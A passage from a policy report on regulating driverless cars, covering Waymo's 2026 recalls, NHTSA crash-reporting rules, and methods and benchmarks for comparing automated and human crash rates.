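The construction-zone recall followed a similar course. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that marked a ramp as closed. A Bay Area couple described a Waymo speeding through a construction zone with police behind it. Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026) reports more than a dozen incidents by June 2026. Waymo paused its freeway service and prepared a software update. The recall covered 3,871 robotaxis, according to TechSpot's *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones* (2026).

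The problem then returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon withdrew from freeways nationwide.

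Waymo's second recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. The remedy for now is to keep them off freeways. That protects road workers, but it means that five months after the first recall, Waymo still had no software fix it was willing to rely on.

California could act quickly because it issues permits. NHTSA has no permit to withdraw, and in a recall it usually depends on the company to propose a remedy. But California's order and both recalls applied only to Waymo, so a rival could start a freeway service without showing that its cars recognize a closed ramp.

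### Emergency scenes

In early July 2026, NHTSA's Morrison called on all developers to stop their cars from interfering with first responders. He told Bloomberg that the agency wanted to make clear "this is not acceptable". According to Claims Journal, he pointed out that crews arriving at an emergency don't bring extra people to move a driverless car. NHTSA planned to meet with developers over the following weeks.

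The agency didn't need advanced data analysis to find this problem, because San Francisco's fire chief had complained publicly in 2023 about robotaxis getting in the way of her crews. The national demand came about three years later. It reached further than a recall would have, but it set no test, pass mark or deadline for companies.

The wider problem remained at the end of November. On the same day as its second freeway recall, Waymo recalled the same 4,488 vehicles because they might not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Rivers reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Morrison's planned competency standard may eventually cover emergency scenes, school buses and construction zones, but as of early December none of these failures had led to a binding federal rule for all developers.

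### Whether anyone must be hurt first

Regulators need not wait for a crash, when a new rule would come too late for the people involved. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) points out that NHTSA can treat a flaw as a safety defect before it injures anyone. Waymo, for example, reported no collisions in its school-bus recall or its second freeway recall.

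NHTSA's usual method does require waiting. Vincent (2021) explains in *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety* that investigators normally compare a model's failure rate with that of similar vehicles. They therefore need several failures, and they may spend months or years sorting through drivers' unreliable accounts. Vincent, a former chief counsel of NHTSA whose paper had Intel's support, argues that an ADS's sensor record can justify a recall after one crash.

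He goes too far when he adds that every crash caused by an ADS proves an unreasonable risk. By that test, a fleet with one such crash in 100 million miles would be defective, however many crashes by human drivers it had prevented. A recall after every crash would be tolerable if each recall required only a small software update, but Waymo's freeway recall shows that withdrawing a service may be the only reliable remedy.

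The better reply is to revise rules after near misses and traffic violations as well as crashes. This would have caught all three problems above. It would protect people less from a new system whose first serious mistake kills someone. Fodouop would apply his method to test vehicles too, but companies also test on public roads, as Uber was doing when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. A new system should therefore have to pass some tests before it drives on public roads, even if the regulator expects to improve those tests later.

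### Faster rules, better tools and guarded data

Ordinary rulemaking is too slow for this purpose, and Fodouop accepts that his plan needs an act of Congress. He wants a partial exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that generally makes agencies publish a proposed rule and consider comments before they adopt it. He leaves the replacement procedure for others to design, but notes that environmental regulators already revise some decisions as evidence comes in. Losing public comment would be a drawback, because outsiders might be the first to notice that a rule about grey coats will make cars brake for shadows.

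The GW Regulatory Studies Center draws the opposite conclusion from the nearly 20 years it took to set federal standards for electric-vehicle safety. It would have NHTSA rely on its defect powers while the technology is changing quickly and leave detailed standards for later. Waymo's record weakens that argument, because the failures continued after two quick recalls.

NHTSA could shorten the delay by writing a broad test at the start. Like the emergency braking test, a construction-zone test might set limits and allow any arrangement of cones, signs and barriers within them. After a failure like Waymo's, the agency could test every company's system on the same layout. It would need a new rule only for failures outside those limits.

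The agency would also need people who can run the simulations. Fodouop concedes that government struggles to compete with private companies for them, but he notes that the Food and Drug Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and the Securities and Exchange Commission have all built expertise in AI. Waymo's recalls suggest that hiring experts would not be enough. The company had its own logs, engineers and simulators, and its cars still drove into closed lanes after the first recall. NHTSA, working from outside, might have approved the same fix, which is another reason for it to put more effort into testing repaired cars than into diagnosing their software.

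Companies may want to withhold the data to protect trade secrets or avoid lawsuits. Fung and colleagues object that a 2025 change to NHTSA's crash-reporting order lets companies mark even the plain description of a crash as confidential. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a complete log could reveal how a company's software makes decisions, but the position of the cones on a closed ramp is not a trade secret. NHTSA could keep the log private and publish a reconstruction of the scene, so that every other developer could test its own cars in it.

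## Counting automated and human crashes on the same terms

A reconstruction can explain one crash, but a regulator has to count crashes to find out whether a fleet has too many. With today's records, the obvious comparison, a company's reported crashes per mile against the human crash rate, can make a fleet that is safer than human drivers look more dangerous.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, provides figures that show this. From July 2021 to December 2024, the federal files contain 372 crashes on public roads involving Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, so they had 7.45 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. A direct comparison puts Waymo's crash rate 83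 per cent above the human rate, but Teoh and colleagues conclude that Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers.

The two answers differ because people and companies don't report the same crashes. A human crash enters the police data only if someone reports it. Teoh and colleagues cite a federal estimate that over half of all American crashes in 2019, and about a third of those that injured someone, went unreported. Some were too minor to need a report. In other cases, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), drivers wanted to avoid higher insurance premiums. A robotaxi company records every trip with sensors and faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it fails to report. The federal data on robotaxis can therefore include crashes as minor as a scraped bumper, which would be missing from the police data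 if a person had been driving.

Scaling up the human crash rate to include unreported crashes doesn't ensure a fair comparison with Waymo's. If police in Waymo's cities also heard about fewer than half of all crashes, the true human rate was above 8 per million miles, and Waymo's 7.45 would look slightly better than average. But this assumes that unreported human crashes resemble the minor contacts that companies report, and there is little evidence that they do.

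### What companies must report

The Standing General Order is the only national source of crash reports for automated vehicles. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to named companies (106 in 2026), which must report certain crashes on public roads if the ADS was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A crash can be reportable even if the automated car touched nothing, as long as someone alleges that its driving contributed to another vehicle's collision.

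The 2025 amendment dropped many minor crashes and relaxed some deadlines. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe the differences, which for ADS vehicles are as follows:

| Type of crash | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within one day | Report within five days |
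| An airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Any other crash | Report the following month, however slight the damage | Report the following month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the ADS vehicle struck something |
| Two companies are responsible for the same vehicle | Both report | One reports, unless the other knows something materially different |

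NHTSA wanted to filter out incidents in which another vehicle hits a stationary ADS vehicle and does little damage. There were probably many of these, because the ADS vehicle struck the other party in only 68 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed from the older reports. Reported crashes per mile would have fallen in June 2025 even if driving had not improved, so a trend that spans the change is hard to interpret.

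The new threshold is closer to the rules for human drivers, who must generally report crashes to police if damage exceeds $1,000 in California and Texas or $300 in Arizona. The rules still differ for some minor crashes. If an ADS vehicle taps a parked car and does $200 of damage, the company must tell NHTSA, but a human driver would be below the threshold in all three states. ADS vehicles also carry expensive sensors in exposed places, so a light knock can more easily cause over $1,000 of damage.

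A company has to report a crash only if it has "notice" of it. Consumer Reports (2026) worries that this lets carmakers avoid reporting by not collecting crash data from their cars. It cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. NHTSA replied that notice can come from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, but a company still doesn't have to report a crash it never hears about. The problem is smaller for robotaxis, whose operators normally monitor every crash, and would grow if people began to buy their own ADS cars.

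### The missing miles

No national rule requires ADS companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, while other companies publish little or none. Teoh and colleagues found 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that might have merited a police report, but without Cruise's mileage they could not tell whether that record was good or bad.

NHTSA declined to close this gap in May 2026. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, which was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. Requiring companies to report mileage would change the order's focus and add to their burden, and the agency can still request mileage during an investigation.

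This defence is reasonable when the order is used to find defects, because a single report of a car driving into a closed lane can justify an investigation, whatever the fleet's mileage. The defence is weaker now that NHTSA also plans an ADS performance rule, which OMB lists as including metrics to track safety outcomes. Crashes per mile would be the natural metric, but the agency has no regular source of mileage data.

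The extra burden would probably be modest. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report ADS crashes each year and estimates that complying with the whole order takes companies 19,208 hours. If each of the 67 spent two hours a month on a mileage report, the time NHTSA allows for a crash report, this would add 1,608 hours, or about 8 per cent.

Carmakers have already pooled mileage on a larger scale. MITRE (2025), a non-profit research organization, used vehicle-level mileage from several manufacturers to study driver assistance. Some cars sent their mileage electronically, and dealers recorded the mileage of others during visits. The manufacturers' methods varied and changed over time, yet the results agreed with earlier studies. A robotaxi operator should find mileage easier to collect because it runs the cars itself. But MITRE's data came through a collaboration with government, and a mandatory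 standard would also need data from companies that would rather not collaborate.

### The Insurance Institute's method

Before they could compare crashes, Teoh and colleagues had to remove duplicates from 1,692 federal records covering July 2021 to December 2024, which left 977 incidents. Companies had often filed several updates on one crash, and sometimes two companies had reported the same crash, such as Cruise and its owner, General Motors. NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts may exceed the number of crashes for this reason.

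They then excluded 239 incidents. In 107 of them a person was driving, 88 happened off public roads, and 76 were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Some met more than one of these conditions. Two more had descriptions too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

For each of these, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. Asking only whether damage exceeded the legal threshold would have ignored the many human drivers who don't report crashes above it. Other researchers have added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total, or compared only severe crashes, which people are more likely to report. Comparing only severe crashes requires less judgement but leaves far fewer crashes to study.

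An airbag deployment always counted as reportable. The researchers judged a police report unlikely if someone complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each crash, and when they didn't, they discussed it until they did. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. To be cautious, they treated every maybe as a yes, so 22 per cent of the crashes counted as possibly reportable.

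The coders' answers fit other information in the files. There was some sign of police involvement in 16 per cent of the crashes they coded "no", 42 per cent of those they coded "maybe" and 68 per cent of those they coded "yes". The share they considered possibly reportable also rose with the ADS vehicle's speed, from 14 per cent when it was stationary to 55 per cent at 45 miles per hour or more.

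### Waymo's rate by city and crash type

The rate comparison covers only Waymo because no other company's mileage was available. Of Waymo's 89 possibly reportable crashes, 64 happened in driverless operation. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes from the surrounding urban areas in Arizona, California and Texas, where people drove about 222 billion miles. It excludes freeways because Waymo's driverless cars were not yet using them.

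| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

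We can learn almost nothing from the Austin result, because Waymo's rate there would have been 48 per cent below the human rate with one fewer crash and 55 per cent above it with one more.

Waymo's mix of cities did little to tilt the overall comparison in its favour, even though it drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where people had the highest crash rate of the four cities. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there gives an average of 3.84 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate is 67 per cent below that. The San Francisco comparison is harder to interpret because the human figures include Oakland and other places outside Waymo's service area.

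The results also vary by type of crash:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo per million miles | Human per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle rear-ends it | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 77% lower |
| Single-vehicle crash | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower |
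| Collision with a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 76% lower |
| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher |
| Any crash with a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The rear-end figures cover crashes between two vehicles, and some categories overlap. The rear-end results make sense because a car that constantly monitors the road should rarely hit the car ahead, but it has less control over whether the driver behind hits it. The figure for cyclists is based on three crashes. It may also be too high, because companies had to report even very minor contact with a cyclist, while police rarely hear about it.

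All of these rates depend on how the researchers interpreted short, often vague descriptions that the companies wrote. For Waymo's driverless cars, the researchers counted 64 crashes in 50 million miles and dismissed another 308 as too minor. At the human rate, the cars would have had about 203 crashes over that distance, so the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 for Waymo's rate to match the human one.

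A stricter check also counts dismissed crashes that showed signs of police involvement, which averaged 16 per cent across all companies. If that share of Waymo's dismissed crashes should have counted, its total would rise to about 113, and its rate would be 44 per cent below the human rate instead of 68 per cent. This probably overstates Waymo's rate, since police can attend an incident without filing a crash report. Counting only the 25 crashes that the researchers were sure about puts Waymo's rate 88 per cent below the human rate. The evidence that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than people is therefore strong, but the size of the difference is much less certain. The evidence also applies only to Waymo, and to driving that ended before its freeway service and the 2026 recalls.

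Teoh and colleagues call their method "unsustainable" because three people had to read hundreds of descriptions and the numbers are growing fast. They note that Wiacek and others, who coded reports up to June 2025, had nearly 50 per cent more incidents with only six more months of data. NHTSA now expects about 5,400 reportable ADS crashes a year, more than five times as many as the IIHS study covered in three and a half years. IIHS President David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring" of a large expansion.

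### Jang's comparison without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) gets around the mileage gap by comparing the mix of crashes. If 20 of every 100 human crashes involved a single vehicle, but only 8 of every 100 ADS crashes did, the ratio of the ADS share to the human share would be 0.4. Calculating this ratio doesn't require mileage, so the comparison can include every company that files reports. But the ratio doesn't measure how often the cars crash, because a fleet that doubled its rate of every type of crash would have the same mix as before.

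Jang reduced 3,773 federal filings to 2,450 relevant incidents from 2021 to 2026. The human data came from the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of police-reported crashes. Because that sample so far runs only to 2024, the comparison was limited to 828 ADS incidents, and Jang focused on the driverless ones. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, used each company's description to classify the incident by the crash types in the national sample.

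Jang also had to decide which ADS crashes were serious enough to compare with police-reported ones, and used two definitions. The first counted crashes with at least a minor visible injury, an airbag deployment or a towed vehicle. The second used written criteria for whether a reasonable person would call the police. Jang varied both definitions and accepted a difference only if it appeared under every version.

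Two types of crashes made up a smaller share of ADS crashes than of human crashes. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, the share of ADS crashes was between 0.23 and 0.46 times the share of human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.56.

The single-vehicle finding is more reliable. Jang checked the language model against separate coded fields that identify many of these crashes. The model had missed none of them but had wrongly labelled a few others as single-vehicle, and correcting that error would make the difference larger. In the IIHS counts, single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of Waymo's possibly reportable crashes (6 per cent) than of human drivers' (13 per cent).

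Jang could not check the turning crashes as directly, because the coded fields don't show which way each vehicle was heading. Missed crashes could account for the difference only if the model missed more than half of them, which seems unlikely. Jang also calculated a rough upper limit by counting every coded left turn or U-turn as crossing another vehicle's path. With that limit, the difference remained in the plain comparisons but disappeared when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble the conditions in which ADS vehicles drive, so this finding still depends on the model having read the descriptions correctly.

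Each ordinary two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so the ratio of striking to struck across all human drivers is 1. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless vehicles, the ratio was 0.121, which means the ADS vehicle hit another vehicle about once for every eight times another driver hit it. Teoh and colleagues' counts for Waymo, 2 striking and 13 struck, give a similar ratio of 0.15.

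Bad driving could produce a low ratio, because a car that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit from behind. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars. With 13 crashes, that difference could be due to chance, but the mileage data show no sign that Waymo's low ratio came from being hit more often.

### Tow trucks, empty cars and "driverless"

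Jang's results also show that some apparently objective fields, most clearly towing, mean different things for a robotaxi and a private car. In the full set of ADS incidents, the ADS vehicle alone was towed in 791 crashes, while its crash partner was towed in 159. Companies send a tow truck for a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, since the ADS vehicle is so often stationary when someone else hits it.

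Counting any tow as a sign of severity can make an ADS look less safe than it is. When Jang counted crashes this way, backing crashes appeared 10.3 times as common among ADS crashes as among human ones, and same-direction sideswipes appeared 2.2 times as common. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no backing crashes qualified, and the sideswipe ratio fell to 0.34. NHTSA's five-day reporting rule uses any tow as a trigger, so a standard that simply counted five-day reports would have the same problem.

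Empty cars distort injury figures in the opposite direction. A human-driven car always has someone inside who can be hurt, but about half of the driverless vehicles in both studies' crashes were empty. In Jang's sample of more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28 per cent of driverless ADS crashes and 66 per cent of human ones. When the ADS vehicle had people inside, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty vehicles account for about 42 per cent of the gap. The adjustment isn't perfect, because cars carrying passengers and empty cars driving to their next pickup may use different roads at different times.

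The same effect probably inflates the 81 per cent reduction in Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS study, 45 per cent of crashes with an occupied Waymo involved a known or possible injury, compared with 19 per cent of those with an empty one. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others did, the reduction would have been roughly 74 per cent. Whether to make this adjustment depends on the purpose. An empty car really does spare an occupant from injury, and the public benefits from that, but it is no evidence that the software drives well. (If empty trips add traffic, some of the benefit disappears.)

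Companies don't even use the same code for driverless cars. Where the federal form asks for the type of driver or operator, Waymo enters "None", but Cruise entered a code for remote operators. A researcher who selected only "None" would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from any other company. Including the remote code adds 120 crashes, all from other companies. But some of those crashes may involve cars that a person was driving remotely, because the code doesn't distinguish remote driving from remote advice.

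Using a language model, as Jang did, could reduce the workload that made the IIHS method impractical, but the model can't fill in details missing from a description. Jang compared the descriptions with the coded fields and found that 18 per cent of the crashes with an airbag deployment had descriptions that didn't mention it. The model classified these crashes as not reportable. The companies' wording also affected the model's results. The recorded points of contact showed that the ADS vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Jang also made changes that should have had no effect, such as renaming the company, and the model's classification changed in about 18 per cent of cases.

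### The RAVE checklist

Scanlon and 14 colleagues published the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist in 2025 to set common rules for comparing ADS and human crash rates. It lists the difficulties of these comparisons and ways to overcome them, both for people who carry out such studies and for people who need to judge them. Teoh and colleagues describe reconciling the differences in crash reporting as one of the checklist's key recommendations, and cite it in explaining why they counted doubtful crashes against the ADS. Teoh and Kidd helped write the checklist, as did Scanlon and Kusano, who worked on Waymo's own crash studies.

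The two 2026 studies follow that recommendation in different ways. Teoh and colleagues made one set of judgements and leaned towards caution, while Jang used several definitions and discarded results that depended on the choice. Both are good research practice. A regulator could use the checklist to decide which studies deserve attention, but it would not work as a legal test, because a manufacturer needs a single count that it can check for itself. On a sample built to match the IIHS one, Jang classed 26.8 per cent of crashes as possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 per cent in the IIHS study. Using Jang's criteria instead of the IIHS ones would raise a fleet's crash rate by about a quarter, which could be enough to put it over a legal limit.

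### Fields for a binding standard

A standard should therefore rest on coded facts that need as little interpretation as possible. IIHS (2026) sent NHTSA a list of improvements to the crash files in April, and Jang's results suggest a few more. Together they point to these fields:

| Field | Flaw it would fix |
|---|---|
| Monthly miles by location, road type and whether a person was supervising | Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate a rate |
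| One up-to-date record per crash, with a permanent number | 1,692 records described 977 incidents |
| Who or what was driving at the moment of impact | The 30-second window includes crashes with a person driving |
| Whether remote staff were driving the car or only advising it | Waymo and Cruise used different codes for driverless cars |
| Injury severity on KABCO, the five-level scale used in police data | The federal order's own scale may not match it |
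| Type of damage to each vehicle, with sensors listed separately | "Minor damage" might mean a scratched bumper or a broken rear window, and costly sensors inflate repair bills |
| Which vehicle was towed, and whether it could still be driven | Companies tow cars that a person could drive away |
| Number of people in each vehicle | About half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty |
| Crash type and points of contact, in the federal codes | Descriptions reflect the company's point of view |
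| Which reporting rule applied | The June 2025 change removed many minor crashes |
| Road name and a public account of the crash | Nearly all the descriptions in the IIHS study had redactions |

Some companies have claimed that their entire description of a crash is confidential. Consumer Reports argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely qualify as confidential. IIHS could not see why companies redact road names, which other crash databases include. With the other fields in place, a standard would depend less on the description, but investigators would still need it to understand unusual crashes.

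Adding a police report number would let NHTSA find the same crash in state records, check the company's account and see how often police record ADS crashes. NHTSA would still need the other fields, since a company may call the police more or less readily than an ordinary driver would.

With these fields, NHTSA could also choose a measure that avoids most of the reporting problem, such as crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deploys. Police data and the federal ADS files both record airbag deployment, and whether a crash counts doesn't depend on whether a vehicle was towed or had an empty seat. Fewer crashes would count, so a new fleet would need many more miles to prove its rate.

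NHTSA kept the order unchanged in May 2026 but plans to make it a permanent regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment on what the agency collects. NHTSA can't fix the human data by itself. Its national sample can't be narrowed to one city or state, so researchers have to combine state files that use different codes, and many of California's crash records lack coordinates. Official mileage figures also changed sharply in 2024, when reported human driving off the freeways rose by more than a quarter in the San Francisco area and fell by nearly a fifth in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in state reporting. They found that it made little difference to their conclusions, but under a legal limit, a similar change could affect which fleets pass even if no car drove differently.

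## Which human driver should be the yardstick

Waymo's driverless cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, according to safety figures on the company's website. That is 90 per cent fewer than human drivers in San Francisco but 71 per cent fewer in Phoenix, because human drivers in San Francisco have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile. If the standard required a tenth of the local human crash rate, Waymo would just meet it in San Francisco and clearly miss it in Phoenix, even though its own crash rate is lower in Phoenix.

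A rule that an ADS must be "safer than a human" has to specify which human. The main options are to compare the ADS with all drivers in the same area, drivers on the same streets at the same hours, drivers of newer cars, or a mathematical model of a sober, attentive driver.

### Everyone in the same area

Waymo's main comparison is with the whole driving population of the places it serves, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers took human crashes from police records and human mileage from state data, and sorted the crashes into 11 types. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction compared with the human benchmark, 96 per cent. Waymo's own staff wrote the study, though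 a journal peer-reviewed it.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The injury result has been stable. Jang cites an early Waymo study that found an 80 per cent reduction over only 7.1 million miles. The Insurance Institute's independent study, which counted police-reportable crashes, found a reduction of 68 per cent.

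Part of the 82 per cent difference comes from raising the human rate to account for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent below it. Waymo acknowledges that the estimate is national and that reporting may differ between cities.

The human rate must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because an ADS fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes. In 2022, Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles and had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make a fleet that drove exactly like the public look 74 per cent worse than human drivers.

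Waymo says it uses all human drivers as its benchmark because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, as researchers did with electronic stability control. For that purpose, the average should include drunk drivers because they are part of current traffic.

### The same streets at the same hours

The average human crash rate for a whole area is too lenient a benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly on low-risk roads and too strict for one that drives mostly on high-risk roads. Taxi services often drive in dense districts, where people crash more, because their customers are there.

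Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, developed a way to adjust for this. All of them worked for Waymo. They divided each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres, calculated the human crash rate in each cell, and averaged the rates in proportion to Waymo's mileage:

$$B = \frac{\sum_s m_s\,\lambda_s}{\sum_s m_s}$$

Here $m_s$ is the fleet's mileage in cell $s$ and $\lambda_s$ is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a fifth of their miles downtown. Their overall rate is 3.2. For a fleet that drives three-fifths of its miles downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 5.6. If the fleet's own rate is 2.8, it is 12.5 per cent below the overall human rate but 50 per cent below the adjusted benchmark.

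For Waymo's first 21.9 million miles, the adjustment raised the human benchmark by 10 to 47 per cent in San Francisco, depending on the severity of the crashes, and by 12 to 20 per cent in the county around Phoenix. In Los Angeles the change ranged from 7 per cent lower to 34 per cent higher. The cells are so large partly because traffic counts for small local roads are patchy, and a quiet side street gets the same human crash rate as a busy avenue in the same cell.

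Waymo's logic for raising the benchmark is sound, although a company that does this for its own product invites suspicion. Anyone can repeat the calculation, because Waymo publishes the mileage and human crash counts for each cell.

Time of day is harder to match because official mileage figures are annual averages. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, another Waymo study, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, used traffic volumes from the data company Inrix instead. Crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m., at 2.00 to 4.82 times the overall rate on weekdays and 2.67 to 6.23 times on weekends. Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and hours would have had 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall crash rate. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than this matched group and 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Compared with the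 unmatched average, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 69 to 75 per cent, so the adjustment accounts for some but not most of Waymo's advantage.

A benchmark matched by hour gives a fleet credit for driving at hours when people drive worst. Darkness makes driving harder for everyone, but alcohol and fatigue also raise the human crash rate at 2 a.m. Software has neither problem, though it still shares the road with drivers who do. This credit is fair in an estimate of how many injuries the fleet prevents, but too generous in a test of how well the software drives.

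Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), whose work Jang summarizes, matched individual crashes by their conditions and found results less favorable to automated vehicles. They compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had an ADS or driver assistance to 35,113 human crashes. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. This is weak evidence about robotaxis because the sample includes driver-assistance cars, but it is a reason to check performance in poor light separately.

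Local benchmarks also have the practical advantage of being available before the first robotaxi arrives. Waymo's researchers have already prepared many of them. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) covers fatal crashes in the 50 most populous US urban areas, and *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) adds freeways, which the website's comparison leaves out.

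The fleet's own local rate takes much longer to establish. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimated how much weight an insurer should give Waymo's record in a single city. Even with 116 million miles across four cities, the estimate was only 12 to 46 per cent, with the rest going to the combined record of all four. A regulator who judged Waymo city by city would face the same problem.

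### Drivers of newer cars

The average human-driven car is many years old, and an ADS usually runs on a new one. Some of a robotaxi's safety advantage might therefore come from better brakes, or from crash-avoidance features that a person could also buy.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested this with insurance claims from 25.3 million driverless miles. Peña (2026), in *Written Testimony*, to a Senate committee, describes the study as a partnership between the two companies, so it was not independent of Waymo. (Mauricio Peña is Waymo's chief safety officer.) They compared Waymo's claims with those of all human drivers and, separately, with those of people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021:

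| Type of claim | Waymo compared with all drivers | Waymo compared with drivers of newer cars |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

The table implies a real difference between the two human groups, even though its two columns look almost the same. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims. At the rates in the table, all drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance, and drivers of newer cars about 64 and 20. The newer-car group therefore had about 14 per cent fewer property claims and 20 per cent fewer injury claims for the distance driven. Waymo's 92 per cent reduction in injury claims is uncertain because it is based on only two claims, and one more would have lowered it to about 88 per cent.

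These are third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from another vehicle's insurer. They leave out many crashes in which that vehicle was blameless, such as when it was hit from behind at a red light, so they come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do. The human figures are based on where policyholders live and are reweighted to match the ZIP codes where Waymo drives. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier Swiss Re study built this way did not correct for road type.

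The whole difference also shouldn't be credited to the cars, because people who own newer cars may be older, richer or more careful than average, and the driver's effect can't be separated from the vehicle's in the claims.

The newer-car benchmark appeals to regulators because it keeps up with technology. As automatic emergency braking becomes standard, people will crash less, and a limit tied to the latest cars will tighten without a new rulemaking. The drawback is uncertainty for manufacturers, who could fall out of compliance even if their vehicles drove no worse than before. NHTSA could compromise by fixing the benchmark for several years at a time and announcing each change well in advance.

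### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

United Nations Regulation 157 governs automated lane-keeping systems, which Wagner, of the German Aerospace Centre, describes as essentially Level 3. The Regulation's text, as reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, sets minimum following distances, such as 26.7 metres at 60 km/h. Where it has no specific rule for a hazard, it requires the system to reduce the risk at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" could.

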